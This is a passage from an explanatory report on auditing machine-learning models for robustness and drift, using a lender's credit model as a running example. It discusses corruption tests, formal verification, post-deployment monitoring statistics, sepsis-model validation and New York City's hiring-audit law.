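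The researchers cite models' worse performance on the distortions as part of the evidence that they are new, though the distortions could simply be harder. But they also measured how far the images' features lie from those of a large web collection, and the gap was substantially wider for the new distortions than for ImageNet-C (about 70 against 40). In an audit, familiarity matters for any kind of data. If 5% of incomes in the lender's training data had the wrong units, the loan model might have learned to cope with that fault. Passing a test with the same fault would then be evidence that the model can handle wrong units, but not that it can handle a new fault.

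### Artificial damage and natural change

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found little support for treating corruption tests as evidence that a model will cope with change in general, as developers sometimes do. The researchers tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including artificially damaged images and unmodified photographs from new sources.

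Since accuracy on old images largely predicts accuracy on new ones, a simple comparison of scores would have misled them. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on new images and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate, though it loses far more. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

*ρ* = acc(new) − *β*(acc(old))

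Here *β* is the accuracy on new images expected of an ordinary model with the same accuracy on old images. A model with a positive *ρ* is more accurate on new images than expected.

Across the non-standard models, such as those with special robustness training, effective robustness to image corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set. One explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. In the best case, it narrowed the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6% to 7.5%.

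Taori and colleagues' result concerns averages over many corruptions, and they do not conclude that corruption tests are useless. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better, but training on them did not make models much more robust to newly collected images. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. It also cites evidence that tests with artificial blur are a good guide to real blur.

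The more recent *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Taori and colleagues. The researchers tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing performance on artificially damaged images with performance on photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. The overall correlation was 0.76, and they concluded that artificial damage is a reliable proxy for real-world damage.

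The two findings are compatible, because Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores. A generally better model scores higher on both sets of images, which raises the correlation even if resistance to artificial damage contributes nothing extra. Their results varied widely by condition. The correlation was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, but 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial changes in brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did. A test's usefulness is therefore hard to judge from how realistic the damage looks to a person.

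An auditor can accept a corruption test as evidence of how the model handles the fault the validator injected, at the severity tested. Before the auditor accepts it as evidence about a real fault, the validator should show that the injected fault affects the model in the same way. For example, the lender could reproduce last year's unit error in clean records and check whether the simulated error rate matches the actual one. The test provides no evidence about concept shift, because corrupting an income field cannot reproduce borrowers who default for a new reason.

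### Searching for the worst damage

Testing with random faults shows what a typical fault might do. Zhu and colleagues built a program that searches for the most harmful pattern of damage within a limit on the share of records affected. The program treats the model and the data-preparation code as a black box, and mostly damages the training data.

A model that identified diabetes had an F1 score of 0.95 on records from 905 people in India. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. The table compares a pattern of missing values that other researchers wrote by hand with one that the program found.

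| Share of records affected | F1 with the hand-written pattern | F1 with the pattern from the search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

The program had removed values for people who had diabetes, no family history of it, and at most two pregnancies. Unlike the hand-written pattern, this one depends on the outcome. Zhu and colleagues consider such patterns realistic, citing loan data that lack repayment histories for the people most likely to default. The result shows how much damage missing data can do, but not how likely that damage is. A lender should ask whether any process in its business could produce the pattern before spending money to prevent it.

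Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, tested whether deliberately corrupted data harms a model more when the economy is under stress. She split Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 into calm and volatile periods using the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US share prices, and trained a separate boosted model on each group. She then altered the inputs of 2,000 test loans for each model, within a fixed limit, to do as much harm as possible.

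| Effect of the attack | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Rise in missed defaults, with a cut-off at the median risk | 0.9% to 2.3% | 1.6% to 5.8% |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Rise in expected loss | 212.5% | 197.8% |

Baviskar emphasises that AUC fell 1.97 times as much under stress as in the calm period. But accuracy and expected loss worsened slightly more in the calm period, so the conclusion depends on the measure. A more basic problem is that both models ranked borrowers almost perfectly before the attack, with an AUC of 1.0000. Baviskar attributes this to how easily the chosen inputs separate defaulters from other borrowers. No lender can predict default that well from an application, so leakage is the likelier explanation, perhaps from a field filled in after the loan went bad. Repeating corruption tests on loans from good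 and bad years is sensible, but this study is weak evidence for how much the results would differ.

### Mathematical proof

A search that finds no harmful change may have missed one. Formal verification can rule out that possibility by proving a statement of this kind:

for every *x*′ within distance *ε* of *x*, decision(*x*′) = decision(*x*)

Suppose the loan model gives an applicant with an income of 30,000 a risk of 4%, and the lender refuses anyone above 6%. The validator wants to test the claim that a recording error of up to 10% in income cannot turn this approval into a refusal. As in a monotonicity check, the prediction can change only at income values where one of the model's trees splits. If six of these values lie between 27,000 and 33,000, they divide the range into seven parts, and the validator can prove or disprove the claim with seven predictions, one for each part.

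Proof becomes harder when several inputs may be wrong at once. With seven parts for each of ten inputs, there are 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 282 million, for one applicant. Verification software therefore calculates an upper bound by adding up the highest contribution each tree could make within the permitted ranges. If the risk is below 6% even at that bound, no permitted error can cause a refusal.

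If the total is too high, the result is inconclusive, because the trees may not all reach their maximums for the same input. For example, one tree might add a point to the score only when income is below 30,000, and another only when it is 30,000 or more. Adding their maximums gives a bound of two points, but the true total is always one. When the result is inconclusive, the software can split the range into smaller parts and try again, which takes more time. Programs that check neural networks use a similar method, calculating bounds layer by layer.

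Owotogbe and colleagues list verification among the methods that can require so much computing power that an auditor has to test less. The networks used in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification software, have included aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units, and image classifiers with millions of parameters. α,β-CROWN, which uses graphics processors to calculate bounds, won every year from 2021 to 2024. But a proof about a large network usually shows only that very small changes to particular images do not alter its answer, which is much weaker than proving that the network is reliable.

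#### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large to verify in this way, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how to obtain a guarantee by sampling. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer has a probability of at least *p*, which must exceed one half, then no change to the input smaller than

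*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, for example, *R* is about 0.64. The user has to estimate *p* from samples, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, rather than with certainty.

The method needs only black-box access and works for a network of any size, but Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. On ImageNet, they could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images against any change of size 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical input of about 150,000 colour values, moves each value by only a third of one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

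The guarantee also covers only the vote, so to rely on it the lender would have to replace its model with the smoothed version. Distance between loan applications is hard to define. The lender can't add a little random noise to a category such as "self-employed", and it would have to decide how many pounds of income equal one year in a job.

#### Standards and practical use

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods. Neither part sets a pass mark for a particular use, and neither is a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act. Because the titles refer to neural networks, a boosted tree model falls outside the series.

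A proof of robustness does not show that a decision was right. A model that approves everyone is perfectly robust, because no error in the inputs can change its answer. A proof that covers errors of up to 10% in income also does not cover a clerk who enters a twelfth of the correct figure.

The loan model's validator can still use exact checks on one input at a time, which are quick for decision trees. Suppose the validator proves that a 10% error in income would leave the decision unchanged for 9,200 of the 10,000 test loans. An error of that size could change the decision for the other 800, so the lender could have a clerk recheck the payslip before deciding on similar applications.

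## Watching models after deployment

Shift tests, corruption tests and proofs cover only the changes that somebody anticipated. Once the loan model is in use, the lender can watch for the changes that happen by tracking the inputs, outputs and outcomes.

| What the lender tracks | Example | When it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of self-employed applicants, blanks in the income field | Immediately | The same kinds of applicants defaulting more often |
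| Outputs | Average predicted risk, share of applicants refused | Immediately | The same, because an unchanged model gives identical applicants identical predictions |
| Outcomes | Defaults within 12 months | After a year | How refused applicants would have repaid |

Tracking outputs is still worthwhile because an input the model barely uses can change a lot without affecting decisions. A sudden jump in refusals is also often the first sign of a software fault.

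### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure changes in inputs or predictions with the population stability index (PSI). The validator sorts cases into bands and compares each band's share in the old data, *p*, with its share in recent data, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) · ln(*q* / *p*)

If the loan model's mix of borrowers moves from 80/20 to 50/50, the index is 0.42.

| Borrowers | Old share | New share | *q* − *p* | ln(*q* / *p*) | Contribution |
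|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.470 | 0.141 |
| Self-employed | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.916 | 0.275 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 should be investigated. These limits are not based on how much harm a change does. With error rates of 18% for self-employed applicants and 8% for others, the loan model exceeds the lender's 12% limit once the self-employed share passes 40%, where the index is only 0.20. If that share instead fell to 2%, the index would be 0.45, even though the overall error rate would improve to 8.2%. Small samples also inflate the index. With ten bands and 100 applications a month, the index would average about 0.09 by chance alone.

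The index cannot detect a change in the relation between income and default. Suppose 40% of borrowers earn less than 30,000 and 7% of them default, while 2% of the others do. Interest rates then rise, and the default rate in the lower band doubles to 14%. The overall default rate goes from 4% to 6.8%, but the bands still hold 40% and 60% of borrowers, so *q* − *p* is zero in both and the index is zero. An index of the model's predictions would also be zero. The change will show up only in the outcomes, which take a year to collect in full.

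False alarms are also common. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated 12 years of monthly checks on loan portfolios whose spread of risk scores rose and fell in cycles. The relation between scores and outcomes never changed, yet the population stability index (PSI) passed the industry's alarm level at some point in every run.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

Outcome tests avoid this problem, but false alarms accumulate over repeated tests just as they do over many checks made at once. If each monthly test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound model has an 84% chance of at least one in three years. Xu's simulations gave similar results: ordinary 95% intervals, recalculated each month, missed the true value at least once in 82% to 86% of 36-month runs. Dividing the 5% among the 36 months largely solved the problem, but it made the intervals 52% to 68% wider,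 and the validator has to decide the number of tests in advance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a sequential test, which a validator can repeat after every new outcome for as long as the model is in use. The validator first chooses a measure of error and a tolerance *ε*, the largest increase that would be acceptable. From the original test sample, the validator calculates *U*, an upper confidence bound on the old error rate. As outcomes arrive, the validator keeps recalculating *L*(*t*), a lower bound on the new error rate after *t* cases, and raises an alarm when

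*L*(*t*) > *U* + *ε*

An ordinary lower bound is reliable only at one sample size chosen beforehand. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that are wide enough to hold at every sample size at once, so if the error rate has not risen by more than *ε*, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

Because the lender sees outcomes only for approved loans, it might monitor their default rate. In the test sample, the model approved 9,000 loans, of which 200 (2.2%) defaulted. The upper bound on that rate is about 2.5%, so with a tolerance of one percentage point, the lender raises an alarm when the lower bound on the rate after deployment passes 3.5%. If the true rate doubles to 4.4%, a standard sequential bound typically triggers the alarm after about 4,700 completed loans, compared with about 2,000 for a test that the validator runs only once. At 9,000 approved loans a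 year, the lender takes about six months to grant 4,700 loans, and each takes another year to run, so the lender learns of the problem about 18 months after it began. Being able to test as often as it likes adds less than four months to that delay.

The test ignores harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently trigger an alarm. Moving the digits within the image did, although that change looks the mildest to a person.

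*L*(*t*) describes the average since monitoring began, so two good years can hide a recent fault. The validator can avoid this by starting a new test every month, but the guarantee is then much weaker. At the 5% level, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, whereas a single ongoing test has a 95% chance of never raising one.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that audits in general should take the form of continuous estimates of the risk that a system breaks a stated requirement. They acknowledge that somebody must first write a requirement precise enough to measure. This is easy for default rates but often not for fairness or safety.

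### Separating more defaults from worse ranking

Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee assumes that cases are independent, but borrowers share an economy, so their defaults are linked. In a recession, the test may raise an alarm because default rates rise, while the model still ranks borrowers just as well. The lender would then need to adjust the predicted probabilities without rebuilding the model.

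Xu's method separates the two problems. It assumes that

log-odds of the outcome = *α* + *β* · (predicted log-odds)

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The intercept *α* raises or lowers everyone's risk together. The slope *β* measures how strongly the outcomes follow the model's predictions, and a slope of zero means the predictions are useless.

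Suppose the predicted odds of default for borrower A are twice those for borrower B, and exactly one of them defaults. If *β* is 1, the chance that it was A is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. If a recession triples both borrowers' odds, the chance is 6 / (6 + 3), which is still 67%. If *β* falls to 0.5, A's odds are only 1.41 times B's and the chance drops to 59%. So once the validator knows how many loans defaulted, the chance that particular loans defaulted depends only on the slope, *β*. Xu combines this evidence over the months in a sequential test with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm about the slope. A separate test tracks the level.

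Xu applied the tests to 1.3 million US mortgages from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from lenders. The models predicted early repayment rather than default. Xu retrained one model every January and left the other as it was in 2015. Between January 2016 and August 2025, the level test raised an alarm for both models, first in January 2018, and the main slope test raised none. A lender following this method would have recalibrated the models and kept them.

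But another of Xu's rules, which compares slopes estimated from different starting months, signalled a fall in the unchanged model's slope in April 2018. Xu had also predicted a slope alarm for that model before seeing the data, and chose the main slope test only after seeing the results. The main test's failure to raise an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the old model was still sound. Slope tests can also be slow. In simulations where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 within a year, one version took a median of 45 months to detect the fall. Another method took 16 months, but it raised false alarms in 81% of runs where only the level had changed.

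Many lenders plot AUC every month, but one month of low AUC is little reason to retrain. Xu kept the real portfolios and the real number of repayments, but drew at random which loans repaid early, using a constant slope. This simulation reproduced 70% to 78% of the monthly variance in the retrained model's AUC.

### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

A lender that doesn't want to wait a year can estimate accuracy from the model's own predictions. If the 9,000 approved loans have an average predicted risk of 2.2%, the lender expects about 200 defaults. If next year's approved borrowers average 3%, it expects 270. The estimate is right if the model is calibrated for the new borrowers, which requires that people with the same inputs still default as often as before. If their default rate doubles while their applications stay the same, the lender still expects about 200 defaults but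 gets about 400.

More elaborate methods have the same weakness. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by replacing real errors with errors predicted by a second model. Schelter and colleagues' performance estimator, which learns from injected faults, also works without outcomes. Such methods can be good at detecting when more applicants belong to groups the model handles badly. None can detect concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the data they receive would be the same with or without it.

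A few real outcomes help a great deal. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of outcomes with another model's predictions for the remaining cases. The basic estimate is

error rate = average predicted error on all cases + average (actual − predicted error) on the checked cases

This method suits work where outcomes are expensive to check but available without a long wait. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, so nobody would notice a missed disease. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the cleared images. Suppose the software clears 10,000 images and a second model predicts that 1% of them show disease. Radiologists read 500 of them and find disease in 2%, while the second model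 predicted 1% for those same 500. The estimate for all the cleared images is then 1% + (2% − 1%) = 2%. The readings correct for the second model's errors, and if that model is good, the estimate is more precise than one based on the 500 readings alone. The lender can't use the method to shorten its wait, because no expert can look at a new loan and see whether it will default.

### Models that never worked at the new site

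A deployed model that performs badly may never have worked at that site, though people often assume that it has decayed. These two problems are easy to confuse if nobody tested the model locally at the start. The Epic sepsis model, the best-known failure in this field, is an example.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested that model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. Besides finding the AUC of 0.63, they examined how much the alerts would help doctors. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

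This was one measurement over less than a year, so it contains no evidence of decline. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The higher AUC that Epic reported therefore partly measured how well the model predicted a different outcome.

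Results also depended heavily on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, with almost all the variation between results due to real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

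In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis predictor, a gradient-boosted model that hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted it first. The old version, which ran silently alongside, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site.

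| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The right cut-off differs so much between hospitals that Michigan would miss far too many cases if it used Emory's. Even these better figures leave out some difficult patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time, up to 30% of cases at one site. Using the model may also inflate its measured performance, because the study's definition of sepsis requires doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues found no significant change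 in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely.

Medical imaging algorithms also often perform worse at new sites. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on data from elsewhere. Performance fell for 81% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 49% and at least 0.10 for 24%. No characteristic of the studies predicted which algorithms' performance would fall most, so a hospital can't use the published description to judge whether it needs a local test.

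A lender that buys a credit model can test it on loans from before the launch to tell whether the model got worse or never performed as well as the vendor reported. Suppose the vendor reports an AUC of 0.80 and the lender measures 0.70 after two years. If the model also scores 0.70 on the lender's older loans, it never reached the vendor's figure for that lender, and retraining it on the vendor's latest data may not help. If it scores 0.80 on those loans, something has changed since the launch.

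### Models that lost accuracy over time

To show that a model's performance has decayed, researchers have to follow the unchanged model at the same site. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) did this in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, which examines an algorithm the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The researchers applied the original formula, fitted to 2016 data, to 27.8 million yearly records of 7.2 million veterans and counted the top tenth of scores as high risk.

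The model's performance did not decline significantly from 2016 to 2018. By the end of 2020, its AUC remained stable, but the share of patients flagged as high-risk who went on to be hospitalised or die had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,300 more false alarms a year.

Much of this fall occurred because the algorithm always flags a tenth of patients, while hospitalisation or death became rarer during the pandemic, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients. In both years the flagged group contained about 48% of the patients who had one of these outcomes, so the algorithm found them about as well as before. Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm without the inputs that had changed most, but this did not reduce the drift. The extra false alarms still mean more work for a clinic that has to visit everyone on the list, but the clinic could shorten the list instead of replacing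 the algorithm.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) found clearer losses in performance in four clinical systems that one healthcare organisation used unchanged for 18 to 24 months. The table compares the tests before launch with results from the seventh month onwards.

| System | AUC before | AUC later | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
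| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope is the *β* in Xu's formula, and a value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. In the first six months, the slopes fell by 0.11 on average but AUC fell by only 0.02, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have noticed the problem late.

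Calibration worsened as more inputs went missing or arrived late, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran. Changes in patients' demographics were only weakly related to the decline. As a simple precaution, the lender could count blanks and delays in its data feeds every day, which doesn't require outcome data. But the systems are anonymous and all belong to one organisation, and the study can't prove that missing inputs caused the decline.

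Other results suggest that AUC is a poor early warning. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 had a slightly higher AUC over the next six years (0.875 against 0.860), but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Managers who relied on the bed forecast would have had a serious problem that the usual AUC chart did not show.

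Not every model gets much worse after deployment. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports only a modest fall in AUC when hospital staff began using a model that predicts deaths after surgery, even though the patients differed from those in the training data. The widely quoted figure that 91% of models degrade comes from a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets, and *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that the figure is not an estimate of how many deployed tools will get worse. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use, and its researchers found few practical published reports on monitoring to learn from (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*).

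### What regulators require after release

US bank supervisors leave most of the design of monitoring to the bank, and they set no alarm level for the population stability index (PSI). In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies base the frequency of monitoring on the type of model, its materiality and how often new data arrive. If a model gets worse, the bank may adjust it, rebuild it or apply an overlay, which is a manual correction to the model's output.

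The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to set up post-market monitoring. Under Article 72, they must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an auditor can ask to see it. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, and firms that use the system must monitor it and inform the provider of risks. For credit scoring, these duties should take effect with the other postponed rules in December 2027. As with accuracy, the provider chooses the measures and alarm levels.

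Monitoring a deployed model is harder for a vendor than for a lender that built its own. The vendor can see a shift in inputs if its customers send applications to its servers, but the customers hold the repayment records. Unless the contract requires them to share those records, the vendor cannot detect concept shift.

Monitoring is of little use if the firm can't act on the results. In the US, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could delay a needed repair. The manufacturer can avoid this delay with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote such plans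 into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. The plans are optional, and a change outside the plan may still need a new review.

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends setting the thresholds for action in advance and finding the cause of a decline before choosing a remedy. It also recommends that developers repeat every pre-launch test whenever they change a model. One reason to retest comes from Xu's mortgage data, where an alarm for the retrained model in January 2005 coincided with its first scheduled retraining after monitoring began. The update itself may therefore have caused the change in slope.

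## What surveys and case reports show about audits in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to make firms audit their AI. It has applied since July 2023 and was one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The law covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

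### What New York's hiring audits measure

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Suppose a tool scores 600 men and 400 women, and 330 of the men and 170 of the women score above the median. The rates are 55% and 42.5%, so the ratio for women is 0.77.

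An auditor could calculate the ratios in the New York audit from a spreadsheet without seeing the tool. The calculation doesn't show whether high scorers do the job better. A tool that assigned scores at random would have ratios close to 1, an almost perfect result, but would be useless to the employer. The New York audit is much narrower than the checks bank supervisors ask for, because it doesn't review the tool's design or compare its predictions with later outcomes.

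The law also sets no pass mark and doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio, although discrimination law still applies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor, or some future standards body, decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list further problems they met while building software for these audits, including the law's data requirements and the reliability of the data.

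### Why a missing audit proves little

Few audits have appeared. Groves and colleagues counted 19 in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report a more systematic search, in which 155 student investigators went through the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

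Some of these employers may not be covered by the law, so the count doesn't show that about 95% of them broke it. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the city's three tests for this: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached by other means. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight can decide for itself that its tool is out of scope, and it does not have to publish that decision.

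An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have one that it considers exempt, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. If only the 18 employers that posted audits used a covered tool, compliance was perfect. If half of all 391 employers did, it was about 9%. Nobody outside these companies can tell which figure is closer to the truth. The city could reduce this uncertainty by requiring employers who consider their hiring software exempt to say so publicly and explain why.

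Published audits may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 employers use covered tools, and 300 of them have tools with an impact ratio below 0.8. If 2% of those 300 publish their audits and 20% of the other 700 do, the public will see 146 audits. Only 6 of these, or 4%, will show a ratio below 0.8, although the true share is 30%. The publication rates are invented, but an employer that dislikes its result has an obvious motive to reconsider whether the law covers its tool.

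### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline were misrouted and never reached it, DLA Piper reports. Complaints are also a poor way to find undisclosed AI. Job applicants often don't know that AI is screening them, and the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to an announcement of the review reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

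The department checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these checks or consulted the city's technology office.

No court has confirmed these 17 potential breaches, and several may belong to the same company, so they do not show that half the companies broke the law. But the two public bodies read the same documents, and the first counted 1 problem while the second counted 17, so a clean result from the first is very weak evidence of compliance. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

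The Comptroller examined only enforcement, and it is still unknown whether the law has made hiring fairer. Finding out would require impact ratios from before and after July 2023, including those of employers that publish nothing. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of a related but different question, how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. The city has a similar problem with its own software. In 2026 another state audit criticised it for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, which could reflect either better reporting or more use of AI.

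### What firms and practitioners report

Surveys cover more organisations than case reports but rely on self-reporting. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked UK financial firms how well they understood the AI they used. Of the respondents, 46% reported only a partial understanding and 34% a complete one. The regulators linked the gaps in understanding largely to models bought from other companies, which made up about a third of all uses. The survey predates most of today's AI agents, so it is better evidence of how little firms knew about simpler systems than of what they know now.

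The firms rated their own understanding of their models, and nobody checked the ratings. A bank that has never looked closely at its vendor's model may believe it understands the model completely, while one that has found three undocumented inputs will answer "partial". A supervisor who sent extra examiners only to firms that reported a partial understanding could easily be choosing the more careful firms.

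In their October 2026 study of robustness audits, Owotogbe and colleagues started with 2,890 records, kept 74 papers, and drew from them 43 requirements that a robustness audit framework should support. They then asked 128 AI practitioners to rate each requirement. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings. The researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported. The practitioners also wrote 586 substantive comments, which led the researchers to add a 44th requirement about external components and the supply chain. This addition is sensible because many lenders buy their models, but the practitioners did not rate it with the others.

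The survey measured whether practitioners considered the requirements relevant and applicable, not whether the requirements improve audits. High agreement is also easy to get when practitioners rate requirements one at a time, because they can approve all 43 without having to pay for any of them. An audit team with a fixed budget has to leave some out. The 5,504 ratings come from only 128 people, each of whom may be generous or strict throughout, so they may be less informative than the same number of independent ratings.

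To test whether the requirements help auditors find faults, researchers could make 20 copies of the loan model's files and plant faults in them, such as the collections field that leaks the outcome or an acceptance criterion dated after the test. Half the auditors would work with the list of requirements and half without it, and the researchers would count the planted faults each group found and the false alarms it raised. Until someone runs such a trial, the list is a good record of what experts consider important, but its effect on audits is unknown.

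In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, first released in 2024, Victor Ojewale and colleagues studied whether auditors have the tools they need. They interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued around 400 tools. They found plenty of tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for change. New York's law fits this pattern. Free software can calculate an impact ratio in minutes, but it can't make an employer hand over its applicants' records or admit that the law covers its tool.

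### How much access an auditor needs

Auditors differ greatly in what they are allowed to see. In Vadlamani and colleagues' rough ranking, a company's own teams have white-box access, while outside researchers and users can usually only query the system. Third-party auditors get something in between, such as documentation and controlled testing, and regulators get at least as much. The researchers expect companies to become more secretive as competition increases, which would make black-box methods more important.

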